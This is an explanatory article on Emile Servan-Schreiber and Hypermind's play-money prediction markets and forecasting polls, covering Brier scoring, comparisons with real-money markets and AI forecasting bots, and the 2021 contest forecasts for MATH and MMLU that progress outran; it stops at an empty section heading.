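# Emile Servan-Schreiber on prediction markets and forecasting AI benchmark progress

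## Servan-Schreiber's firm and how it turns many guesses into one probability

Emile Servan-Schreiber is a cognitive psychologist and entrepreneur who has worked since 2000 on systems that combine many people's forecasts into a single probability. The best known is the prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. A contract that pays 100 and sells for 30 implies a probability of about 30%. Servan-Schreiber runs Hypermind, a firm that operates such a market and supplies forecasts to governments, large companies and think tanks.

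Servan-Schreiber matters to AI forecasting mostly because of a contest Hypermind hosted in 2021, commissioned by the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Forecasters predicted how well AI systems would soon do at MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from high-school to professional level. The systems did far better than forecast. The result was awkward for Servan-Schreiber, who had hoped to improve predictions about AI. Earlier that year, in ActuIA's interview *Forecasting the evolution of artificial intelligence*, he complained that sceptics who call a feat impossible for AI are always wrong, while enthusiasts are usually far too optimistic about dates. He thought governments needed more reliable forecasts than either group offered, and he wanted to find out whether a well-organised crowd could supply them.

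According to Vator's profile *Emile Servan-Schreiber*, he earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 1991 and worked as an AI engineer at the software company Ilog before founding NewsFutures with Maurice Balick. He was chief executive of NewsFutures. He is almost certainly the current "CEO & Chief Scientist" of Hypermind, which also has a "President & CTO".

The firm has changed its name twice. According to Hypermind, Balick and Servan-Schreiber wrote the first NewsFutures market in Annapolis, Maryland, in the spring of 2000, after reading an article by the economist Robin Hanson, and opened it in France first. USA Today's website later hosted an American version, and companies such as the drugmaker Eli Lilly began to ask for forecasts about their own business. NewsFutures became Lumenogic in 2010. In 2012 the psychologist Philip Tetlock brought the firm into the Good Judgment Project, a multi-year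 study, funded by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, of how well ordinary people forecast geopolitics. Lumenogic opened the Hypermind market in 2014 and eventually took its name. Servan-Schreiber (2014) wrote in *Prediction market beats midterm-election statistical models* that the market at first admitted only several hundred "elite" traders, by invitation; anyone may now join. A second IARPA programme, which the firm entered in 2017, led to Prescience, its software for running prediction polls rather than markets.

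### The play-money market

Hypermind's traders bet play-money points instead of their own cash. In *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) explains that everyone starts with the same number of points and nobody gets a refill. A contract pays 100 points if its outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. Each year the best traders share a few thousand euros in proportion to their play-money profits, and these prizes have totaled about €72,000 over twelve years.

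Suppose a contract on whether a certain minister will resign by December trades at 40, and a trader, Ana, thinks the probability is 60%. She values the contract at 0.6 × 100 = 60 points, so she expects an average profit of 20 if she buys at 40. She gains 60 if the minister resigns and loses 40 if not. Other traders have posted offers to sell at 40, 45, 52 and 63. Ana accepts the first three and leaves the fourth because its price is above 60. The latest price, 52, becomes the market's new probability, 52%.

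This works only if somebody has posted offers. On a question with few traders, the operator can instead install an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and raises it as people buy. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, describe the one that the Good Judgment Project used. It follows a formula of Hanson's:

price of "yes" = 100 × e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

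Here y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts bought so far, and b is a constant. The larger b is, the less each purchase moves the price. The project set b at 250 and gave every trader 10,000 in play money. With b at 250, buying 100 contracts moves a price from 50 to 59.87. To push her contract from 40 to 60, Ana would have to buy about 203 of them at an average price of 50. That would cost about 10,140, slightly more than the 10,000 she was given.

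A trader's influence therefore depends on how many points she has left. If Ana had already lost half of her endowment, she could raise the price only to about 51 before running out, however sure she felt. If she had doubled it, she could raise the price to 60 and still have nearly half her points for other questions. A sensible trader wouldn't stake everything on one question, but the same logic applies to smaller stakes. If Ana's 60% estimate is well founded, she gains an average of 20 points on every contract she buys at 40, and the seller loses an average of 20. Over many questions, points move from worse forecasters to better ones, and those who lose their points cannot buy more.

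Servan-Schreiber regards this as an advantage over real-money betting, where a rich trader can move a price without knowing anything. He writes in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (2026), a Bloomberg Opinion column, that in those markets "the big money that moves prices is not necessarily the smart money". With equal endowments, he says, traders can gain influence only by being consistently correct. That is a bit too strong, because one large bet can make or break a trader's balance, as Atanasov and colleagues note. They also found that traders' earnings rankings were less consistent from one season to the next than poll forecasters' accuracy rankings. Lucky traders therefore hold some of the influence in any play-money market, though presumably less after several years than after one.

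### The prediction poll

Many people who know a subject well have never traded and find it hard to turn what they know into buy and sell orders. In a prediction poll, they give probabilities directly. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021) describes the version Hypermind ran for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in 2019 and 2020. Servan-Schreiber and Balick are among the paper's co-authors. A typical question asked how many cases of a disease a country would report by some date, with answers such as "20 or fewer", "21–100", "101–300" and "more than 300". Each participant spread 100% over the answers and could revise at any time. On numerical questions, forecasters can also use Hypermind's software to enter a probability distribution over a continuous range instead of using preset brackets.

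An algorithm then reduces all this to one forecast. It gives more weight to people who have a good record and to people who update often. It keeps only the most recent 30% of forecasts, since older ones may predate important news. It then averages what remains and pushes the average away from 50%.

Say three forecasts of some event survive the cut, at 80%, 60% and 50%, and the first comes from someone whose record earns triple weight. The weighted average is (3 × 80 + 60 + 50) / 5 = 70%, where a plain average would give 63%. For the sharpening, the Good Judgment Project used this formula, with p as the average:

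sharpened forecast = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

With a at 1.5, the value the project used for its ordinary teams, 70% becomes 78%. The adjustment makes sense because each forecaster has only part of the evidence and hedges accordingly. The average keeps that hedging, although the crowd as a whole knows more than any one member and could reasonably be more confident. The weights used in practice can also be much more uneven than in the example. In those same teams, the most accurate forecaster counted for about sixteen times as much as the median one.

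*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, a 2016 study that Servan-Schreiber wrote with Pavel Atanasov, Tetlock and others, shows how much the method of combining forecasts matters. Prediction market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. But polls in which forecasters worked in teams were more accurate than the market once the researchers weighted the forecasts, discounted old ones and recalibrated the result.

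Participants in the Johns Hopkins poll earned points each day by doing better than the median forecaster on a question and lost points by doing worse. Anyone who had not yet answered received the median score for that day, so participants had an incentive to answer as soon as they expected to beat the median.

Forecasts about distant years are harder to reward, because few people will wait a decade for their score. One of Hypermind's solutions is to pay small "drip" rewards at random moments, using the current crowd forecast in place of the actual outcome. The risk is that the scheme may pay people for years for agreeing with the crowd. In the FAQ of *Accurate forecasting with Collective Intelligence*, Hypermind itself recommends prediction markets mainly for events less than 24 months away.

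### Scoring a probability

A poll needs a scoring formula that people can't exploit by reporting a probability they don't believe. The usual choice is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

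The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect their best (lowest) score when they report what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting either 90% or 50% would raise her expected score to 0.25. If the score were the gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring, she would expect 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so forecasters would have an incentive to claim certainty.

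Many researchers, and Servan-Schreiber in his 2026 analysis, add up the squared gaps for every possible answer, which doubles the score on a yes/no question and makes 2 the worst result. On that scale, each step in combining the disease poll's forecasts lowered the score. Sell and colleagues report 0.465 for a forecaster who gives every answer the same probability, 0.331 for the plain average of everyone's forecasts, 0.276 for the average of the most recent 30%, and 0.245 for the full algorithm.

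Calibration is a different property. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Hypermind puts a chart of its market's calibration at the centre of its publicity. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster can still give almost no information about which events will happen. If 40 out of 100 questions turn out "yes", a forecaster who answers 40% every time is perfectly calibrated, even though she hasn't distinguished any question from any other. Her Brier score, in the simple version, is 0.24. Suppose a second forecaster puts 85% on 40 of the questions, of which 34 turn out "yes", and 10% on the other 60, of which 6 do. He is just as well calibrated, but has a better Brier score of 0.105.

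Very good forecasters differ from decent ones mostly in discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Atanasov and colleagues compared polls of "superforecasters", people from the top 2% of earlier rankings, with polls of everyone else. Calibration error was practically the same in both, at 0.009 and 0.008, so a calibration chart alone would not have shown which group was better. Discrimination (where higher is better) was 0.44 for the superforecasters and 0.37 for the others, and this difference produced nearly the whole gap between their Brier scores of 0.18 and 0.25.

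Forecasters can express a prediction of a quantity, such as a test score, as a 90% credible interval, a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. If a forecaster gives 30 to 50 for next year's best score on some exam, she allows a 10% chance that the score will fall outside that range. Over many such forecasts, about nine in ten intervals should contain the true value. If only five in ten do, her intervals are too narrow. As with calibration, a high hit rate is not enough to make forecasts useful, because an interval of 0 to 100 would contain every exam score.

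### The recipe for a wise crowd

Servan-Schreiber calls stupidity the natural state of crowds in a November 2025 talk, published as Servan-Schreiber (2026), *Mesures, démesures et modèles de l'intelligence collective*. He says they can overcome it with diverse opinions, independent minds and an objective method of aggregation. A group should vote when it has to choose, average when it has to estimate, and bet when it has to predict. It should not try to reach consensus, which in his view kills collective intelligence at birth.

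His own systems follow the recipe loosely. In the disease poll, participants saw the crowd's forecast only after making a first forecast of their own, and the version they saw left out the weights and the sharpening. In a market, traders see the price from the start. In the 2016 study, the polls that beat the market were the ones in which teammates could talk to each other. In practice, independence seems to mean that people have a reason to disagree when they know better, whether or not they have heard what others think.

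For the value of diversity he relies on the diversity prediction theorem, from the social scientist Scott Page's book *The Difference*. On the blog Midas Oracle he gave it as "Collective Error = Average Individual Error – Prediction Diversity". The errors here are squared errors, the collective guess is the average of the individual guesses, and diversity is their variance, meaning their average squared distance from the collective guess. If the individual guesses are x₁ to xₙ, their average is c and the truth is t, then:

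(c − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − average of (xᵢ − c)²

The proof starts by writing each person's error as the sum of two parts, xᵢ − t = (xᵢ − c) + (c − t), then squaring both sides and averaging over everyone. The squared parts give the diversity term and the collective error. The cross term contains the average of (xᵢ − c), which is zero because c is the mean of the guesses. Rearranging what is left gives the theorem.

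Suppose three people guess that a party will win 38, 47 and 68 seats, and it wins 50. Their squared errors are 144, 9 and 324, which average 159. The collective guess is the mean, 51. The three guesses lie 13, 4 and 17 away from it, so their diversity is (169 + 16 + 289) / 3 = 158. The collective error is 159 − 158 = 1. The group is off by one seat, while its best member is off by three. The group does well here because the errors fall on both sides of the truth and mostly cancel. The identity also holds when everyone errs in the same direction, but the collective guess is then still wrong.

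Servan-Schreiber concludes that a group can make up for a lack of expertise with more diversity of opinion, and that this explains how a mixed group of lesser experts can beat a better one. Hanson, whose article had inspired NewsFutures, sees little connection between this and prediction markets. When Page asked him how their views were related, he answered in *When Differences Make A Difference*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that there was "almost no relation". Hanson argues that markets work by giving people "incentives to shut up when they do not know" and rewarding those who trade on real information, which helps whether or not diversity does. His account of the mechanics is more convincing, at least for markets, because a market price depends on who chose to trade and how much they had to stake, and is not an average of anyone's guesses. The theorem fits the prediction poll much more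 closely. It also holds for weighted averages, as long as the same weights are used in all three terms, and stops applying only at the last step, when the algorithm makes the average more extreme.

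## How accurate his crowds have been, with play money and with AI models

Servan-Schreiber's main claim about prediction markets is that good design makes them accurate, even without real money. He has argued this since 2003, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to set up a market in geopolitical events. Members of Congress objected to betting on national security, and the Pentagon quickly cancelled the plan. Some of the plan's defenders, including the economist Justin Wolfers, replied that a market needs real money to predict well. Servan-Schreiber, who was running the play-money market NewsFutures, challenged Wolfers on a Washington Post forum to bet a bottle of wine on the question.

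### Play money against real money

They settled the bet with American football. In *Prediction Markets*, Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004) compared NewsFutures, a play-money market, with TradeSports, then the largest real-money prediction market operating in the United States, over a season of more than 200 games. They also entered both markets' prices as forecasts in a public contest against 1,947 people. The economist Christoph Siemroth points out that the contest used a quadratic scoring rule, so only consistently accurate forecasters could finish near the top. Both markets were ahead of 84% of the individuals from the first week. After the Super Bowl, the play-money market was sixth and the real-money market eighth.

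Servan-Schreiber now says that money "did not matter at all", but he and his colleagues were originally more cautious. They speculated that two effects had cancelled out, which would mean that money does matter. Real money may give traders more reason to look for information, while play-money markets may combine that information better because influence depends on past success and not on wealth.

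Sixth and eighth place are effectively a tie, and the result comes from one season of one sport. More games wouldn't fix another problem, which is that anyone trading on NewsFutures could look up the odds at TradeSports or a bookmaker. If NewsFutures had a team at 50 and the bookmakers had it at 60, a trader could expect to earn points by buying until the gap closed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a play-money market can keep up with real-money betting when both exist, but much weaker evidence that it would do as well if there were no real-money betting.

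The same doubt applies to his second comparison. During 2016 and 2017 he tracked Hypermind's daily probabilities against two real-money markets, PredictIt in the United States, which capped each trader's stakes, and Betfair in Britain, which didn't. He used four events: the Brexit referendum, Donald Trump's nomination, Trump's election and Emmanuel Macron's election. Hypermind was by far the smallest of the three markets and the most accurate on all four events. On average it was 16% better than PredictIt and 17% better than Betfair.

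Four events are a very small sample, however many days he scored, because all the daily prices for one election are scored against the same result. He also picked these events because they had shocked people, and in an upset the market that was least sure of the favourite gets the best score. Suppose one market gives the eventual winner a 20% chance and another gives 25%. Their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.56, so the second market looks 12% better. Had the favourite won, the same five-point difference would have made the second market's score 56% worse (0.0625 against 0.04). Macron's victory is harder to explain this way, since he was the clear favourite by the runoff. But a fair test would need many more elections, including unsurprising ones.

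### Markets against polls, and the disease project

Good Judgment Project researchers tested other design choices, but their markets used play money, so the results don't show the effect of real stakes. In the 2016 study that Servan-Schreiber co-wrote, carefully combined team polls beat the market. Atanasov and colleagues later explained that the polls did better when the answer was still months away, and that the two methods were about level in the last few weeks.

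That market was an auction in which people traded only with each other. In their 2024 paper, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 1,300 forecasters to either an auction or a market with an automated market maker, and compared the results on 147 questions. The market maker produced more accurate prices, especially on questions with few traders. Hypermind relies on offers that its traders post, so its markets with few traders are probably its least accurate.

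They then compared team polls with markets that had a market maker, running each method with a small crowd of superforecasters and with an ordinary crowd about three times as large. Polls and markets were about equally accurate. The superforecasters were more accurate than the ordinary crowd under both methods, and that gap was far larger than any difference between the methods.

This supports Servan-Schreiber's view that organisation matters, though the part that mattered most was choosing people with good records. Hypermind does this by letting poor traders run out of points and recruiting its panel of elite forecasters from those who do well. Atanasov and colleagues give some support to that method of recruitment, finding that people who had excelled in a market later did as well in a poll as people who had excelled in polls. The larger crowd's loss fits less well with his emphasis on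 diversity, since that crowd presumably held a wider range of opinions.

The disease-forecasting poll for Johns Hopkins is in one way a better test than football or elections, because the forecasters had hardly any betting on disease outbreaks to copy. About 500 public-health professionals from 88 countries took part, along with dozens of Hypermind's best forecasters. Servan-Schreiber told ActuIA that individual experts' forecasts for the 19 diseases were generally no more reliable than random ones, but the combined forecast was better than those of the best individuals.

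The published scores fit that account. The plain average of everyone's forecasts scored about 0.13 better than a forecast that gave every answer equal probability. If the typical expert did no better than that equal-probability forecast, the diversity prediction theorem implies that the whole gain came from disagreement among the forecasters.

Equal probabilities are easy to beat, though, because someone who knew last month's case count could often rule out several answers immediately. A simple extrapolation of recent cases would be a harder test. Tara Kirk Sell, who led the project at Johns Hopkins, told Congress that the crowd typically called outcomes about three weeks early. How useful that is depends on the question. If a country has already reported 290 cases and the question is whether it will pass 300 by the end of the month, calling the result three weeks ahead takes little foresight.

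### The 2026 accuracy report

In July 2026 Servan-Schreiber published an analysis of Hypermind's whole trading history, which covered 1,141 resolved markets and 981,180 trades over twelve years. He used the last traded prices to calculate a Brier score for each day of each market, on the scale where 2 is worst. He then averaged the daily scores within each market and averaged the results across markets, giving each market the same weight. Hypermind scored 0.322, against 0.580 for a forecaster who gives every open answer the same probability.

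That is a 44.5% improvement, though he reports 45.6%, apparently because he averaged the separate improvements for markets with two answers and markets with more. Hypermind did better on the 694 two-answer markets, scoring 0.249 against 0.500 for chance, than on the 447 markets with more answers, where it scored 0.435 against 0.703. In 78% of all markets, the correct answer was the favourite for more than half the time the market was open.

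He also wanted to show that Hypermind hadn't done well just by betting that nothing would happen. Of the yes/no questions, 62% ended in "no". Someone who always put 100% on "no" would have scored 0.767, much worse than chance, and he takes this as a sign that the questions were contested. But a forecaster who is always certain gets the worst possible score on every miss, and would do worse than someone who always said 50% unless more than 75% of the questions ended in "no". A fairer comparison is with a forecaster who said "62% no" every time, who would have scored 2 × 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.471. Hypermind scored 0.222 on these questions, less than half of that, so the fairer comparison also supports his conclusion about skill.

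He took the data for the comparison with Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest real-money prediction markets, from Brier.fyi, an independent project that scores forecasting platforms. The Brier scores here run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and all the figures use prices from the midpoint of each market's life.

| | Hypermind | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, own mix of topics | 0.119 | 0.165 | 0.199 |
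| Brier score, reweighted to Hypermind's mix of topics | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.151 |
| Average calibration error (percentage points) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Contracts behind the calibration figure | 3,371 | 9,222 | 347,373 |

Hypermind has the best Brier score, but the platforms' questions were different. The Polymarket and Kalshi scores are based on 259 and 183 markets, with different wording, dates and durations from Hypermind's. Reweighting by topic helps only a little, because two elections can differ enormously in how hard they are to predict. Servan-Schreiber acknowledges most of this and concludes only that the three platforms' scores are in the same range.

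To compare Hypermind with platforms that list yes/no contracts, he scored each answer to a multi-answer question separately, which adds many unlikely answers. A forecaster who knows nothing scores 0.25 on a yes/no question, but only 0.14 per answer on a question with six answers. Some of Hypermind's lead may therefore come from the scoring method, a further problem he doesn't discuss. Hypermind's two-answer markets avoid this problem, and their score of 0.249 converts to about 0.125 on the simple scale, still lower than either rival's score. However, that figure covers the markets' full duration rather than their midpoints, so this comparison is also imperfect.

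He points out that Hypermind's calibration error is within its margin of error, so it can't be distinguished from a perfectly calibrated forecaster, whereas the errors of Polymarket and Kalshi are too large to be due to chance. This difference is mostly a result of sample size. Kalshi has about 100 times as many contracts as Hypermind, so the random noise in its figure is about ten times smaller. Hypermind could be just as miscalibrated as Kalshi, and 3,371 contracts would be too few to reveal it. Kalshi's average also depends heavily on contracts priced between 45% and 50%, which make up 88% of its total. Without them, its error falls to 0.7 points. His analysis fairly describes the result as "parity", but the data don't support the claim in his Bloomberg column that real-money platforms should "envy" Hypermind's calibration.

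He is grading his own firm, and he had to make decisions such as how to treat markets that added candidates partway through. But he has published the trades and the outcomes, so anyone who distrusts those decisions can redo the calculation. The choice of topics is a larger limitation for anyone interested in AI. Elections and geopolitics make up 70% of the markets and economics another 21%, while science, technology and health together account for 4%, or about 45 markets. Forecasts of AI progress can therefore be poor, as they were in the 2021 contest, even if the average over the whole set is good.

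### AI models as forecasters

In the same 2021 interview with ActuIA, Servan-Schreiber said that AI was the best choice where there was plenty of relevant historical data. When an abrupt change made that data obsolete, he said, a human crowd would do better until there was enough new data to retrain the AI. Hypermind offered clients much the same division of labour in *The collective intelligence of hundreds of champion forecasters*, a sales page that was online in 2024. This view was reasonable for statistical models but fits language models less well, because a language model with web search can read current news and reason about a new situation without retraining.

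By 2024 Hypermind was using both human forecasters and AI. An expert group at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on policy, had identified 21 possible benefits of AI and 38 risks. In a summary of the group's June meeting, the OECD (2024) described plans for an experimental exercise that would collect probabilities for such developments with Hypermind's help and compare the answers of AI experts with those of superforecasters. Hypermind writes in its company history that it combined its best forecasters' predictions with those of its own AI system, and that the results appeared in the OECD's report *Futures of Global AI Governance*. The forecasts look ahead to 2030, so it is too early to use them to judge the method.

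Hypermind spun the AI system out as a separate company in 2025. The product, The Forecasting Machine, collects news continuously and combines the forecasts of several leading AI models. Hypermind promotes it by arguing that there are far too few trained forecasters for all the things worth forecasting. Servan-Schreiber is a co-founder, so he has an interest in the claim he makes in the Bloomberg column that "AI bots have reached the accuracy of wise human crowds". He gives no figures there. He quotes Rafał Kierzenkowski, head of the OECD unit that hired Hypermind, who praises the speed and scale of forecasting machines but doesn't mention their accuracy.

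The best available check comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that pits ten of its professional forecasters against AI bots on the same questions. It combines the ten professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another, choosing the bots by their results on other questions. On a yes/no question, the bot team's score is:

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

The score compares the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the outcome that happened. Zero is a tie, and −20 means the bots' probability was about 18% lower than the professionals'.

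The bots averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Wilson (2026) reports a score of −1.25 for the next spring in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, and −0.26 for the summer in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The summer result had a p-value of 0.935, which means that if the bot and pro teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

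The teams may differ in accuracy despite the statistical tie. The spring comparison used 99 questions, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Even at the low end, the bots' probabilities would have been only about 5% lower than the professionals'. Servan-Schreiber's claim holds up well on short-term questions like these, provided that "bots" means a team of the best ones. Professionals still took the first four places in the summer's individual rankings and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so it seems that bots for a crowd need to be chosen as carefully as people.

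Some sceptics have changed their minds. In 2025 Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, he thought they were close to doing so. At the time, bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, and AFP reported that AI systems finished first and second in September.

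Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, is not persuaded. It mainly criticizes ForecastBench, a running test on which several AI systems have become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone and did little updating. Warren Hatch adds in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the newer models and the superforecasters haven't answered any of the same questions. These objections are serious, and the institute admits that its statistical method for linking the two sets of questions becomes less reliable with time. It plans a new round with superforecasters.

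Good Judgment also suspects the AI systems of copying, a worry that also applies to play-money markets. Part of ForecastBench gives the models a current market price before they forecast, and GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's results, found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were given, and none demonstrably beat it. Some developers say their systems do beat market prices. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, repeats one founder's account of an AI that turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, but people whose bots lost money have less reason to report their results.

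The Metaculus contests meet several of Good Judgment's objections. Both teams answer the same questions at about the same time under the same scoring rule, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Good Judgment itself had cited Metaculus as a place where professionals led "by a large margin", but the 2026 results have made that claim out of date. Hatch replies that Metaculus professionals are not Superforecasters, a name Good Judgment has trademarked. Good Judgment's own teams could still be better, but that would need evidence.

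A more important limit is that Metaculus's questions resolve within months, so the bots' tie with the professionals is weak evidence about forecasts several years ahead, such as the ones Hypermind's system made for the OECD.

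## The 2021 contest on MATH and MMLU: design, forecasts and results

In 2021 Hypermind hosted two contests on AI in which human forecasters made predictions years ahead. Hypermind's own contest ran from February to April, and Steinhardt's ran that summer. They are easy to confuse, partly because the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) paid for both.

### Hypermind's own contest

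Servan-Schreiber trusted neither AI's sceptics nor its enthusiasts, and he told ActuIA that the spring contest would test whether a crowd could make credible forecasts for 2023 and 2030. ActuIA's *Hypermind launches major forecasting competition on AI progress to 2023* gives an old example of enthusiasts being too optimistic about dates. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI and later a Nobel laureate, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

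Anyone could enter the spring contest, and the best forecasters shared €6,000. The 26 questions covered hardware and supercomputing, research trends, benchmark performance, and economic impact. Open Philanthropy describes a $121,124 contract with Hypermind for a joint tournament with Metaculus on the same four themes. The spring contest was almost certainly Hypermind's half of that tournament.

Hypermind doesn't seem to have published an assessment of its half. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, assessed the other half for Open Philanthropy. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 Metaculus questions had clear answers. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Across all the questions, these errors roughly cancelled out.

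The forecasts were not very informative either. On Metaculus's logarithmic score, a forecaster who treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely gets zero. The crowd averaged 0.70 on these forecasts, compared with 2.17 on all the site's resolved numerical questions. Prieto doubts that some of the overestimated quantities have much to do with AI, since the supercomputers involved mostly run numerical simulations. Hypermind's crowd made the same mistake about benchmarks in Steinhardt's contest.

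### How Steinhardt's contest worked

Steinhardt's research group had released MATH earlier in 2021 and wanted to know how quickly AI systems would improve on it. Open Philanthropy paid Hypermind directly for the forecasts. The money probably came from a separate contract for $147,180. Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* dates that contract to March 2021 but does not name the contest. Steinhardt later guessed that he would otherwise have hired Good Judgment.

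The contest had six questions, each covering 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Four were about the state of the art on a benchmark, meaning the best score any AI system had reached by each date.

The problems in MATH come from high-school competitions, and a system has to produce the answer itself, so guessing hardly helps. The best score when the contest opened was 6.9%. Steinhardt put expert performance at about 90% and thought most people would get less than half the problems right. MMLU covers 57 subjects and gives four choices for each question, so random guessing scores 25%. The best systems then scored about 50%.

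The other two benchmarks tested vision. Something Something v2 contains short video clips of people handling everyday objects, and the system must identify the action, such as putting one thing on top of another. In Adversarial CIFAR-10, the system must sort small photographs into ten categories after an attacker has slightly altered the pixels to make it fail. It is the only one of the four benchmarks that measures robustness to deliberate attack rather than ordinary ability.

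The two remaining questions were about the computing power used in the largest AI experiments. The crowd expected China's largest experiment to exceed America's by 2025, although the American one was about six times as large when it made the forecast. Steinhardt left both questions out when he evaluated the forecasts.

A score counted if it appeared in a published paper or an official announcement from an AI company by the deadline, even if nobody outside the company could use the system. For MATH, developers could train a system in any way that kept the test problems out of its training. The MMLU rule was stricter and also excluded systems trained specifically on MMLU data. Steinhardt settled unclear cases on MATH himself, while the MMLU rules relied on a public leaderboard.

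The contest was a prediction poll, though some people have called it a prediction market. For each benchmark and date, participants entered a probability distribution over the possible scores. The accuracy figures that Servan-Schreiber published in 2026 come from trades on the play-money market, so they are not evidence that this poll was accurate, and its errors don't count against them.

Each of the six questions had a prize fund of $5,000, for a total of $30,000. Hypermind reserved most of the money for the later dates, allotting $3,000 to 2022 and $12,000 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part. If Hypermind divided the 2022 money equally among the questions, each offered $500 that year, or $7 to $8 per participant. The scoring rule was nearly proper, but forecasters competed for a fixed sum, so anyone who explained a good forecast in public helped their rivals.

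### The forecasts and the first results

In August 2021 the crowd's central forecasts for MATH were 12.7% for June 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they were so high, because he had expected MATH to stay hard for some time. At least one person had told his group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI systems could do. He said that a system that solved more than half the problems would impress him, and that a score of 80% would impress him far more. The crowd's trend implied a score of about 80% by 2028, which he found hard to believe, and he wondered how the forecasters had arrived at it. Still, he gave their view enough weight to raise his own expectations for AI progress over the next four years.

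These were the results on 30 June 2022:

| Benchmark | Crowd's forecast | Best score | Difference (points) | Inside the 90% credible interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Yes |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Yes |

The crowd expected the record score on MATH to rise by about 6 points in the first year, but it rose by 43. The crowd expected the MMLU record to rise by about 7 points, and it rose by nearly 18.

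Two misses out of four is a poor result for 90% intervals, but four is a small sample. Well-calibrated intervals would miss two or more of four independent outcomes about 5% of the time. These outcomes weren't independent, because the same advances in language models raised scores on both MATH and MMLU. It is more accurate to say that the crowd made one large mistake about language models, which affected two of the questions.

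Steinhardt found the CIFAR-10 result somewhat worrying. CIFAR-10 was the only benchmark on which progress fell short of the forecast, and the only one related to safety. But the shortfall was small and within the crowd's interval, so it is weak evidence that safety research in general was falling behind.

AI models beat the MMLU forecast well before the deadline. Gopher, a model from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, scored 60.0% in December 2021, four months after the crowd had forecast 57.1% for June 2022. DeepMind's Chinchilla reached 67.6% in March 2022 (the benchmark's leaderboard lists 67.5%). *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced Chinchilla, points out that this score already beat the 63.4% forecast for June 2023.

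### Minerva and the deadline

The MATH result depended much more on timing. Google published the score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. Until then the record had been about 7%. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence.

The score came from Minerva, which Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) describe in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They built it by training a general language model further on technical material, and it used no calculator or other external tools. Minerva wrote many solutions to each problem and gave the most common final answer. Choosing answers this way added almost 17 points, so a single attempt at each problem would have scored about 33%, still more than twice the forecast.

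If the deadline had been one day earlier, the best score on MATH would have been about 7%. The crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been nearly 6 points too high, and Steinhardt would have had reason to think his doubts about the forecasts were justified. Progress would have been slower than forecast on two benchmarks and faster on the other two. Presumably only MMLU would have fallen outside its interval, since a forecaster in 2021 could hardly have ruled out a year without progress on MATH. Even perfectly calibrated forecasters would miss at least one of four independent 90% intervals about 34% of the time, so few people would have called the contest a failure.

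With the earlier deadline, that verdict would have lasted only a year, until the next round. In June 2023 the best score on MATH was 69.6%, and the crowd had originally forecast 21% for that date.

Measuring the error in time avoids most of this problem. Linear interpolation between the crowd's forecasts for 2024 and 2025 puts MATH scores at 50.3% around the end of May 2025. They reached that level on 30 June 2022, almost three years early, and moving the contest's deadline by a day would not change that gap. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, a talk later that year, Steinhardt (2022) still described progress on MATH as much faster than predicted, and that conclusion is right despite the coincidence.

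### The second round

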